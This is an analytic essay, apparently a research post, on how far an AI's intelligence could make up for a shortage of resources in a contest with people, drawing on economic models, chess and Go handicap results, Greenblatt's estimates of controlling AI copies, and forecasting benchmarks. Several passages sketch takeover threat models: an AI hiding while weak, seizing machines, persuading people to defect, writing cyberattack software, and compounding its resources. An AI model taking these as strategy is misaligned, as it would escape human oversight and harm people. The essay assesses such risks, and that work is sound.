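The evidence that physical capacity grows slowly is better. Kording and Marinescu report that America's capital input grew by 3.4% a year from 1987 to 2024, which doubles it about every 21 years. Meanwhile, the price of a given AI task was halving roughly every six months. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 between 1995 and 2025, but the decline has slowed.

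*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a similar formula and also treats physical capital and thinking as complements. But it counts computer chips as physical capital, along with robots and buildings, while Kording and Marinescu count computing power as part of the intelligence sector. A shortage of chips is therefore a physical bottleneck in its model and a shortage of intelligence in theirs.

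Even when output has a low ceiling, intelligence can give a decisive advantage over a rival. Suppose two countries each start with P = I = 1, and one of them gets unlimited intelligence. With ρ = −2/3, it produces 11.2 times as much as the other. In a ratio-form contest with output as the input, it wins 92% of the time when m = 1 and 99.9% when m = 3. But an AI that starts with only 1% of its rival's physical capacity produces at most 0.112, about a ninth of what its rival produces. It would have to gain control of many more machines, or of people who operate them, before its intelligence could make it the likely winner of this kind of contest.

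### Bottlenecks between tasks

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) studies bottlenecks within research. A research project consists of many tasks, such as choosing a question, running experiments and analysing data. Machines do some of these and people do the rest. The rate of progress depends on a kind of average of the output at each task, and a number θ (theta) determines how much the weakest tasks lower that average.

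When θ is −1, the average is the harmonic mean. If a project has two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, the average is 1. If the output of one task becomes infinite, the average rises only to 2. In Jones's model, the laboratory can also move money from that task to the other, which makes the gain larger.

About two thirds of research spending goes on labour, and Jones assumes that the other third goes on machines. If θ = −1 and machines become infinitely productive at everything they now do, research speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(2/3)², or 2.25. If people keep doing only a fraction h of their present tasks, the maximum becomes 1/(2h/3)². The fraction is squared because each task that AI takes over no longer slows progress and also frees money that the laboratory can spend on the remaining tasks.

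| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 99% | 22,500 |

Within each row, making the machines more productive brings diminishing returns, and the maximum speed-up ranges from 2.25 to 22,500 depending on the row. AI that is good at nearly all tasks therefore speeds up progress much more than AI that is brilliant at a few. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. To reach that threshold in this example, AI must take over slightly more than half of human research tasks, however clever it is. The figures are upper limits because not all non-labour spending goes on things AI could improve. If AI can perform only half of the non-labour tasks and takes over none of the human ones, the maximum speed-up falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

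The value of θ comes partly from a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found that θ was below 0 in all of them and about −1 in the typical one. The study compared teams of people, not machines of different ability, so applying it to AI requires a further assumption. Jones also points out that a computer can run a regression in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't sped up by nearly that much.

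The share of tasks that AI can take over varies greatly between fields. Jones expects AI to multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software, where almost all the work is thinking, and perhaps only modestly in drug development and particle physics, where experiments are much of the work. OpenAI's 88-hour solution of the Navier–Stokes problem fits the prediction for mathematics. An AI seeking power might therefore write new software for cyberattacks much faster than it could develop a new weapon that needs years of physical testing.

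Fast progress in a few fields may do little for the economy as a whole, because the slow fields become the bottleneck. But a modest increase in the growth rate can have a large effect over time. If productivity grows at 1.8% a year for 150 years, living standards rise about 15-fold. At 2.6% a year, which Jones considers much more feasible than a tenfold acceleration, they rise about 50-fold. If two countries started equally rich and only one grew at the faster rate, it would end up about three times as rich as the other.

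### Chollet's ball

Chollet gives a different reason to expect a low total return. In posts from March 2026, he calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". He means that intelligence is how efficiently a mind turns experience into an understanding that works in new situations, and that this efficiency has an upper limit. He thinks smart people aren't quite at that limit but are close enough that further improvement would be marginal. He also expects machines to be faster and have better memories, but thinks people can mostly get those advantages from tools such as notebooks and computers.

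A ratio of this kind must have a maximum, so the main uncertainty is how close people are to it. Towell notes in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to the posts, that people score about 85% on ARC, a set of puzzles Chollet designed to test this ability. But a high score on puzzles that people can solve doesn't show how much better a perfect learner would do on problems people can't solve.

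Towell accepts that people learn efficiently from few examples but argues that the best method depends on the problem. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, no method is best at every possible problem, so a mind that evolved to follow a small group of companions or plan a short series of steps may do badly at others. Towell needs real examples to show that people do badly at problems that matter, because the theorem covers all possible problems, including many that never arise.

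His main example is protein folding. A protein's shape depends on how all the parts of a long chain affect one another at once, but a person can consciously compare only about seven things at a time. Someone can write down 500 variables in a notebook but still has to think about them a few at a time, and may never see a pattern that involves all 500. Scientists worked on the problem for decades with computers and other tools before Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes.

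AlphaFold is good evidence that machines can find patterns that people can't find by thinking alone. It's weaker evidence against Chollet, who could reply that AlphaFold is one more tool people built to extend what they can do. That reply works only as long as such tools serve the people who built them. An AI that pursues its own goals could use this ability against people. Towell also points out that people can't follow AlphaFold's reasoning, though they can check its predictions by experiment. A plan from a more general AI could be much harder to check before anyone carried it out.

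### Many tasks and many copies

Even if Chollet is right about how efficiently people learn, output can still grow when efficiency cannot. A power station that turns 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity can never produce twice as much from the same fuel, but its owner can generate more electricity by burning more fuel or building a hundred more stations.

The same is true of a ceiling on each task. On the curve 1 − exp(−x), an agent with x = 5 achieves 99.3% of what is possible, so perfecting it would add only 0.7%. But if there are 1,000 separate tasks of this kind, 1,000 copies of the agent achieve 1,000 times as much as one. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a reply to an earlier essay by Chollet, argues similarly that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one.

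Copies help less when they all need the same scarce resource. A thousand copies can write a thousand computer programs at once, but if they all need the same particle accelerator, 999 of them have to wait.

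## How many resources an advantage in intelligence can replace

Intelligence can sometimes make up for a shortage of other resources. A small army with a good general can beat a large one with a bad general, but more copies of an AI can't make up for a missing particle accelerator. An *exchange rate* is the amount of some other resource, such as soldiers, money or computing power, that a given advantage in capability can replace. We can measure it by taking resources away from the more capable side until it wins half the time, or gets half the points in a game with draws. The *break-even handicap* is that side's disadvantage in resources at that point.

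Suppose a general with 1,000 soldiers has an even chance against a rival with 1,500 equally good ones. The general's advantage in skill replaces 500 soldiers. If the rival then takes a course in tactics and needs only 1,300 soldiers for an even chance, the course replaces 200 soldiers. Unlike measures in IQ points or Elo ratings, these figures don't depend on how we assign numbers to skill, because we can count soldiers. But we can't tell from them whether the course improved the rival's skill by 5% or doubled it.

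### A formula for the exchange rate

If intelligence multiplies what resources achieve, a simple formula for a side's strength is

strength = q^a × R

Here R is the side's resources, q is the quality of its decisions, and a measures how much quality matters. Two sides break even when their strengths are equal. If the opponent's quality is 1, a side with a thousandth of the opponent's resources breaks even when q^a is 1,000. The table shows the quality needed to break even at this and smaller deficits.

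| Resources compared with the opponent's | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1/10 | 100 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

The decisiveness exponent m doesn't affect these figures, because equal strengths give each side a 50% chance whatever m is. It affects only how fast the odds change as the two sides' strengths become unequal.

The value of a depends on the scale used to measure quality. If we relabel every q as its square, so that 10 becomes 100, a halves and the contest stays the same. Someone who says a is 3 therefore has to explain how to recognise a mind with twice the quality of another.

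The formula also implies that enough quality can make up for any deficit, which may be false. In Kording and Marinescu's main case, output can rise to at most about 11 times its starting level, so a side with less than an eleventh of its rival's physical capacity could never match the rival's output.

### Lanchester's square law

Lanchester's square law also applies when one army's soldiers are more effective than the other's. An army's strength is its soldiers' effectiveness multiplied by the square of their number, so an army half the size of its enemy needs soldiers four times as effective to be equally strong. The number is squared because a larger army fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets.

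The square root of this strength is q^0.5 × R, which is the formula above with a = 0.5. An army with a thousandth of its enemy's soldiers would need each of them to be a million times as effective to match it.

A clever side with few resources can do better than this suggests, because effectiveness in Lanchester's equations is only the rate at which a soldier puts enemies out of action. A clever commander can also change which battles take place. If 1,000 soldiers meet 3,000 equally good ones all at once, they lose, and about 2,830 of the enemy survive. If the commander can instead fight the same 3,000 in ten separate groups of 300, each group has a strength of 300², or 90,000, and all ten together have 900,000. The smaller army's strength is 1,000², or 1,000,000, so it beats every group in turn and ends with about 316 survivors. Good planning has made up for having 2,000 fewer soldiers,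 with each soldier's effectiveness unchanged.

Terrain can change the exponent. In a narrow pass where soldiers fight one against one, most of the larger army has to wait, so a is 1 and strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. The army with a thousandth of the soldiers then needs them to be 1,000 times as effective, rather than a million times. A competent enemy will try to avoid the pass and keep its groups together, so the commander's gain also depends on the enemy commander's skill.

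### Chess with missing pieces

The best measurements come from chess, because players have long evened up games between unequal players by removing some of the stronger player's pieces, a practice called giving odds. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, and each side starts with 39 points.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* (2023), the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap an amateur needs against Stockfish 14, an engine with an estimated rating of 3,549. The amateur was titotal, who estimated their own rating at about 1,100 and their chance of winning an ordinary game at less than one in a million.

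| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| Queen | 1 loss in 10 games |
| Two bishops | 2 wins, 2 losses |
| Rook | about 20 losses before the first draw, and about 30 more games before the first win |
| Knight | lost every game |

The winning method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every chance. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with.

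The results also show that counting resources can be misleading. A rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal scored about 50% with the two extra bishops and won about 2% of games with the extra rook. A rook starts in the corner and usually does little until late in the game, and by then Stockfish had won back most of the difference. An army that takes months to mobilise may similarly be of little use against an opponent who can act in days.

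titotal was replying to an argument by Robert Miles, who compared humanity's chances against a superhuman AI to an amateur's against a grandmaster. Miles thought it pointless to work out the details of such a fight, because one can't expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal answered that an amateur can beat even Stockfish: "All I need is an extra queen." If people discovered a hostile AI early, it might have a huge advantage in intelligence while they had a huge advantage in resources. titotal adds that a less intelligent AI under human control might then defeat a much more intelligent one.

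Critics replied that Stockfish was the wrong engine for titotal's test because it wasn't designed to play at a material disadvantage. It chooses moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly. A player without a queen loses to perfect replies whatever it does, so this method gives Stockfish little basis for choosing a confusing position over a simple one. A human master who gives odds to a beginner keeps the position complicated and waits for mistakes.

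### Engines that expect mistakes

Later engines proved the critics right. Most of the work was done on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did. Its developers first added a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker than itself. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*, from early 2024, put the engine's rating on the chess site Lichess at about 1,800 when it played without its queen in games of moderate length. titotal's rating there for games of that length was 1,600, which predicts a score of about 24% against that early version, compared with roughly 90% against Stockfish.

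With contempt alone, ordinary networks played worse as more pieces went missing, and sometimes played as if absent bishops were still on the board, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). Volunteers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes the method, in which Leela played without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human players.

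The resulting network played 18 games without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes per player plus 10 seconds a move. It won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier results came from the engine Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters with the same handicap. The opponents differed and the Lenderman match was unofficial, but those differences alone can't explain a rise from 33% to 83% of the points. *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* also describes the specially trained networks as much stronger than Leela with contempt alone.

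A third improvement came from changing how the engine looks ahead. Leela's usual search examines more and more positions and concentrates on the best moves it finds for both sides. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the search predicts the opponent's replies. The program examines a few positions to see which replies look attractive at first, then assumes the opponent will keep choosing among them in those proportions. It analyses its own moves as deeply as before. Joshi tested both methods against a fixed opponent, with the engine playing without its queen.

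| Positions examined per move | Wins with usual search | Wins with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the usual search, the engine did worse when it examined 20,000 positions than when it examined 800. Looking further ahead made it better at finding replies that the real opponent would have missed, so it rejected its best traps. With a more accurate model of the opponent, examining more positions helped at every step. The change added about 150 Elo points in online games against people.

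Leela's success with fewer pieces doesn't seem to depend on human opponents getting nervous. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the Leela odds programs, reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that Leela does about as well against programs that imitate human play as against people of the same strength. He attributes part of the odds programs' success to avoiding even trades, the reverse of titotal's method. A side with fewer pieces should avoid such trades because it's better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4.

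### Results against strong players

Grandmasters now lose at handicaps that used to seem absurd, at least in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. They do much better in classical chess, where each player has an hour or more. The table gives points, with half a point for a draw.

| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin, 2025 | 3.5–4.5 |
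| Knight | Blitz | Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Classical | Players in Jerusalem, 2025 | 22–9 |
| Queen for knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 14–20 |

The Benjamin and Caruana scores come from Kaufman's posts in the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Caruana was then ranked second in the world. Kaufman gives the first Nakamura score in another thread, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025). He adds that players in the world's top 50 had scored only 4% in 80 earlier blitz games against the same version.

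The Jerusalem event, on November 29, 2025, is the best test of slow play. The players had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, cash prizes for wins and draws, and organisers who could see that nobody was using a computer. Leela moved at blitz speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela, playing without a rook, won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2,166. A player rated 2,321 with a full set of pieces would be expected to do equally well. Every human winner had an accuracy score of at least 97%, measured against Stockfish's analysis, and some players lost with 90–92%.

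Leela Chess Zero estimates from these games that, in classical chess, Leela would break even against a player rated about 2,400 (international master level) when playing without a rook, and against a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 when playing without a knight. Only two international masters took part and only two games were at knight odds, so both figures are rough. They are consistent with Blass (2025), who wrote in October that the very best players would still beat Leela at knight odds in classical chess.

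In March 2026, Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games against Leela, which gave up its queen for one of the opponent's knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), strong players did so badly with three minutes each that Kaufman added a second per move. Several grandmasters and nine international masters still fell well short of an even score. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose over-the-board blitz rating is above 2,700, finished ahead, by 20 points to 14. Xiong had a losing record on the first day and credited his win to earlier practice against Leela without its queen. Kaufman then announced a challenge in which Leela would play without either knight, and expected that, again, only one of the world's best blitz players could win.

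titotal's general point survives all this, since Benjamin and Xiong each found a handicap large enough to beat a far stronger player. The particular threshold doesn't. In 2023, a queen was enough for an amateur rated about 1,100. By the end of 2025, a player needed to be close to an international master to break even with Leela at queen odds in blitz. Nothing about the rules of chess or the value of a queen had changed in those two years. Anyone who measures a break-even handicap with today's methods has therefore found a minimum for what the more capable side can overcome.

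However, skill can replace only so many pieces. A human who starts with an extra queen wins with good play, so Leela can win only if the human makes mistakes. An engine with only a king can't win however skilled it is, because a lone king can't give checkmate. The formula q^a × R fails in that case, because no amount of quality makes up for the missing pieces.

### The opponent's skill and thinking time

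An extra piece helps a good chess player more than a bad one. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates of how much stronger than their opponent a player must be to win as often as they lose when playing without a knight.

| Player without a knight | Opponent | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 1,800 | 1,400 | 400 |
| 1,400 | 1,100 | 300 |
| 1,100 | 900 | 200 |

Kaufman puts the figure at about 1,000 points when the opponent is an international master and perhaps 50 when the opponent is an average eight-year-old. Beginners give away pieces so often that an extra piece at the start hardly matters.

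The same would hold if people had more money, soldiers and computers than a hostile AI. Those resources would help a government a great deal if it noticed the threat and coordinated its response, but much less if it left its networks open or sent its forces to the wrong place.

How much material an advantage in intelligence can replace also depends on how long the opponent has to think. Leela Chess Zero compares the Jerusalem results with 59 blitz games in which Leela gave rook odds to players from the world's top 50. Leela's performance rating in the blitz games was 2,909, about 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela moved quickly in both, so the difference comes mainly from how much time the humans had to think.

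The two groups of opponents were very different, but a separate estimate gives almost the same answer. In Guier's thread, Kaufman suggests that tripling a human's thinking time is worth about 200 points. Over 60 moves, a Jerusalem player had 120 minutes, while a blitz player with three minutes plus two seconds a move had five. The Jerusalem player therefore had 24 times as long, or almost three triplings, which predicts a difference of about 580 points.

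Some chess programmers therefore give the blitz results little weight. In *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026), Christopher Whittington objects that people miss obvious things at that speed, and asks for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman agrees that Leela would perform several hundred points lower in long games, but says that strong players rarely agree to long games for small prizes and that cheating is harder to detect in them. Both kinds of game are informative about AI risk. A cyberattack that unfolds in minutes would resemble blitz, while a political struggle over several years would, like a long game, give people more time to notice and correct their mistakes.

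### Handicaps in Go

In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board. Lantz reports in *go lives* that the AI program FineArt wins about 90% of its games against professionals who start with two stones, a handicap worth 18 or 19 points. Those games are casual, with one minute per move. In the first serious match of this kind, the program KataGo played Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, who also started with two stones.

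*World Go Champion Shin Jin-seo Defeats AI KataGo in Handicap Match* reports that Shin won the last game by 11.5 points, and that he had five hours for the game while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. If a two-stone handicap is worth 18 or 19 points, KataGo made up only about 7 of those points.

This looks like a much lower exchange rate than in chess, but KataGo has had little of the training that greatly improved Leela. *KataGo new run* (2020) describes a small number of practice games in which a version that examined many positions gave a handicap to one that examined few. The weaker side was also KataGo and shared its habits, so the program could not learn which positions people find hard. A Go program that trained against imitations of professionals might do considerably better against Shin than KataGo did, though nobody can infer from chess how much better.

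### From the board to the world

Chess leaves out much of what decides wars and political struggles. Some of the missing factors would let an advantage in intelligence replace more resources than it can in chess, and others would reduce the amount it can replace.

The fixed rules of chess probably make its exchange rate too low an estimate for the real world. An engine can't invent a new piece or read its opponent's messages. titotal accepts that secret information, new technology and a wider choice of strategies would all favour the more intelligent side. But without fixed rules, the side with more resources also has options that don't exist in chess, such as cutting off an AI's electricity or, in titotal's example, firing a missile at the building that houses its computers.

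An AI that was good at persuasion could also overcome a larger deficit than a chess engine can, because people, unlike chess pieces, can change sides. Suppose an AI controls 10 units of resources and its opponents control 100. It would have to gather 90 more units to draw level, but persuading people who control 45 units to defect would be enough, because each unit adds to its side and subtracts from the other. Alliances can also work against the AI. In the earlier example of an AI against ten countries, its chance of winning fell from 73% to less than 3% when the countries pooled their resources.

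A chess player can't replace lost pieces except by promoting a pawn, but an agent in the real world can delay a fight while it gathers resources. An AI that started with a thousandth of its rivals' resources and doubled them every month would catch up in about ten months if theirs stayed the same. Such growth could raise the exchange rate more than anything else on the list, but only if the rivals let it continue. titotal's argument is about an AI that people catch early. A reader of the essay replied that catching it is itself a contest of intelligence, since a clever AI wouldn't reveal itself while weak.

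Even when players can gather resources during a game, the better one doesn't always win. In the online game Generals.io, players capture land that produces more soldiers, and they can't see most of the map. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program that came first in all ten weekly rankings during its deployment. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games, but only 69.6% of those against people with ratings of 100 or more. A program can therefore be better than every human player and still lose about three in ten games against good ones. Both sides start equal, so the result doesn't show how large a handicap the program could overcome.

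However, Leela's results may overstate how many resources intelligence could replace in a war, because Leela had so much practice. Its special networks learned from large numbers of games at the same handicap, and its operators could adjust the settings after watching it play people. By December 2025, the odds programs had played over a million games online. An AI could not fight the same war that many times. It could rehearse in a simulation, but it would also learn the simulation's mistakes, and its first attempt at taking power might be more like titotal's Stockfish than like the Leela of 2026.

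The deficits in chess are also small. An engine without its queen still has 77% of its material, counted in points, and no chess result measures how a mind would cope with a thousandth of its opponent's resources. Human generals have won battles while heavily outnumbered, so titotal expects people to need far more than a 30% advantage to beat a superhuman AI. In a longer struggle against a much larger deficit, a shortage of something like chips or electricity could be more like having only a king than like missing a queen.

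### Trading quality for copies and speed

In Jerusalem, a single graphics card ran up to 12 of Leela's games at once. The operators could instead have run fewer games and had Leela examine more positions in each. Any owner of an AI faces this choice, because they can use the same computing power for better thinking, faster thinking or more copies.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that an AI company might use a tenfold increase in effective compute to run 3 times as many copies of its AI, make each copy 1.25 times as fast, and raise quality by about 1.2 standard deviations. He applies this split to six tenfold increases, his median estimate for the first year after AI takes over AI research.

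| | At the start | After six tenfold increases |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Quality of each worker | close to the best human researchers | about 6 standard deviations above the human range |

Greenblatt gets the starting speed of 50 times by multiplying factors of 3 for working day and night, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination and 2 for switching to cheaper models on easy work, then rounding down from 60.

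Greenblatt's mix includes three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, which together do 3.75 times as much work. If the company spent the whole increase on copies, it would have ten times as many workers of the old quality. The mix is therefore better only if the improvement in quality makes each worker more than about 2.7 times as productive (10 ÷ 3.75).

Whether a company gains more from smarter models or more copies depends on the work. Greenblatt thinks the best researchers at an AI company achieve much more than typical ones, which suggests that smarter models are worthwhile there. In other fields, being far better than the best human may add little, so the company should run more copies instead. He expects it to do some of both, partly because many tasks are easy to divide and don't need the smartest model.

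Speed can replace copies more easily than the reverse. If a project consists of 200 independent tasks that each take a person a day, 200 copies at human speed finish it in a day, and so does one copy that is 200 times as fast. If each task depends on the result of the one before, the fast copy still finishes in a day, while the slow copies take 200 days. If each task also ends with a day's wait for an experiment, the fast copy takes 201 days and the slow copies take 400, so the fast copy is only about twice as fast overall.

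Speed can also make up for lower skill. In Whittington's thread, Kaufman likens a strong grandmaster playing blitz, with three minutes plus one second a move, to an ordinary player rated 2,200 who has 30 minutes plus ten seconds a move. If the grandmaster is rated about 2,600, then having ten times as long to think makes up for about 400 points, which agrees with Kaufman's figure of 200 points for each tripling of thinking time. Both numbers are one expert's estimates for people playing chess, and an AI could gain more or less from extra time on other problems.

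People who want to control a more intelligent AI could use extra resources to make up for their disadvantage in intelligence. Greenblatt expects AI systems with the quality, speed and numbers in the table's last column would probably be uncontrollable unless people had help from trusted AI systems much better than today's. If people strictly limited the number and speed of the copies, and the copies' quality was only 4 standard deviations above the human range, he thinks a large amount of human checking might just barely be enough to control them.

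## Unpredictability and long plans

A chess player can see the whole board, and only the two players' moves change it. In wars, elections and markets, much of the relevant information is hidden, accidents happen, and the result depends on huge numbers of people who are hard to predict. If chance determines most outcomes in these settings, even an AI far more intelligent than any person might be only slightly better than people at strategy.

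### Error and the time horizon

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, argue for this conclusion in five steps:

1. To choose a strategy, an agent has to predict what its actions will lead to.
2. In any complicated situation, predictions get worse the further ahead they reach.
3. At some horizon, the error levels off at that of a simple rule, such as expecting an average year.
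4. Beyond that horizon, even a brilliant forecaster can't beat the simple rule, which anyone can follow.
5. So an AI would gain a lot from its ability in work with short horizons, and little in long-range strategy.

They compare this to weather forecasting. Computer simulations easily beat simple rules for the next few days, but for a date next year the best forecast is roughly the average for the season. To see why, suppose small errors in measuring today's weather double every two days, and a forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold. The errors would grow that much in about 20 days. Instruments ten times as precise would extend the forecast by only about a week, and instruments a thousand times as precise would extend it by about 20 days.

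Barak and Edelman also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies expert forecasters. He advises working on questions that fall between "clocklike" ones, which people can already answer with simple rules, and "cloud-like" ones, which nobody can answer.

On this view, an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. A client can test a bridge design or a piece of software before relying on it, but nobody can be sure that a ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it. Barak and Edelman imagine an AI whose strategy resembles a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only in light of a vast number of possible moves and replies. In a company, an accident could spoil such a plan at any point, and the directors would have to follow it blindly. They add that chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than doctors, and that an AI strategist's rivals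 would be people with AI tools.

They also expect long-range strategy to be hard to learn. If an AI gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, about 60% of 10-step attempts reach the reward but only 0.6% of 100-step attempts do. AI models have since learned to do much longer tasks, especially in software. But programmers can test software as they go, so this progress doesn't show that AI could learn equally well from strategies that take ten years to succeed or fail.

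The argument's weak point is that an event's distance in time doesn't determine how predictable it is. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, unlike coin tosses, which nobody can reliably call even a second ahead. A reader of the essay objected that scientists often pursue very long plans, citing the Poincaré conjecture, a problem in geometry. Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove it long before Grigori Perelman made the outline work. An AI seeking power could favour long plans made of predictable steps, such as building factories, over plans that depend on who wins the next three elections.

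### Irreducible error

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people are already close to the limit of possible performance at some tasks, including forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interests. They think both tasks have a high *irreducible error*, the part of a prediction's error that no amount of skill can remove, given the information available.

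Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning an election. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0. A forecaster who gives the correct chance, 70%, has an average score of 0.21, and one who says 60% averages 0.22. Perfect judgment would therefore remove less than a twentieth of the second forecaster's error.

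A small gain in accuracy can still be valuable. If a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, a contract that pays $1 for a win is worth 70 cents on average, so someone who knows the true chance and buys the contract for 60 cents makes an average profit of 17%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, reports a founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange for bets on future events. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the AI had already made most of the profits that were easy to find. Alexander attributes such profits partly to speed and diligence, since an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week.

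Irreducible error also depends on what the forecaster knows. Two weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots who would win (*I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*). With access to polls and betting markets, all ten predicted that the Democrats would take both houses of Congress, which they did. Without that information, six predicted that the Republicans would keep the Senate. This was an informal test on a single election, but it illustrates why the limit on forecasting isn't fixed. An AI that could read millions of voters' private messages might have a much lower irreducible error than any pollster.

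### AI systems against expert forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly if the humans worked in teams. They left open how to treat small human weaknesses such as poor calibration. (A well-calibrated forecaster's 70% predictions, for example, come true 70% of the time.) On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who generally disagrees with them, calls this prediction a great test case. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, they may be right about persuasion and research too. He expects a decisive answer by about mid-2028.

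The most direct test so far comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website where a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of the ten best AI programs (bots) answer the same questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability they gave the actual result to the probability the Pros gave it, so a score of 0 is a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the averages for each season.

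| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 60% to something that then happened and the Pros gave it 73%. They would score −1.25 if the Pros gave it just under 61%. According to *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), the spring comparison used 99 questions on politics, business, science, sport and other subjects, all settled within five months. The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. Neither 2026 result is statistically distinguishable from a tie. The best individuals are still human, though, since Pros took the top four places when Wilson ranked everyone separately for the summer.

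A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. According to Epoch AI, the test takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of things like share prices, then scores forecasts on a scale where 50% is an uninformed guess and 100% is perfect. Lightning Rod's *AI Reaches Human Superforecaster Range* reports that in July 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast scored 69.3% overall, and the company's own model was in fourth place with 67.7%.

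The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several AI systems are now statistically level with the superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above them on the market questions. In April, the superforecasters still led the best AI on those questions by 80.3% to 75.8%, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

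ForecastBench is a weaker test than the Metaculus tournament because the people and the AI systems answered different questions. The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and their scores are based on only 57 market questions and 521 database questions, according to *The Copier Line*. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts for question difficulty, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the weaknesses it describes are real.

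Some AI systems may also owe their scores to other people's judgment. When GPT-4.5 could see market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that leading models added almost no information to the market price, and that newer models did no better. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. If that is right, a model could match superforecasters' accuracy without being able to replace the crowd whose prices it relies on. This explanation fits the Metaculus results less well, because Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, though the bots could still look up prices elsewhere.

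Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore survived so far. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but "now-falsified" is premature for forecasting. AI has caught up with expert forecasters without clearly overtaking them. We would expect this if people were near the limit, but also if AI were improving steadily and happened to reach the human level in 2026. Results from the next few seasons should distinguish between the two explanations.

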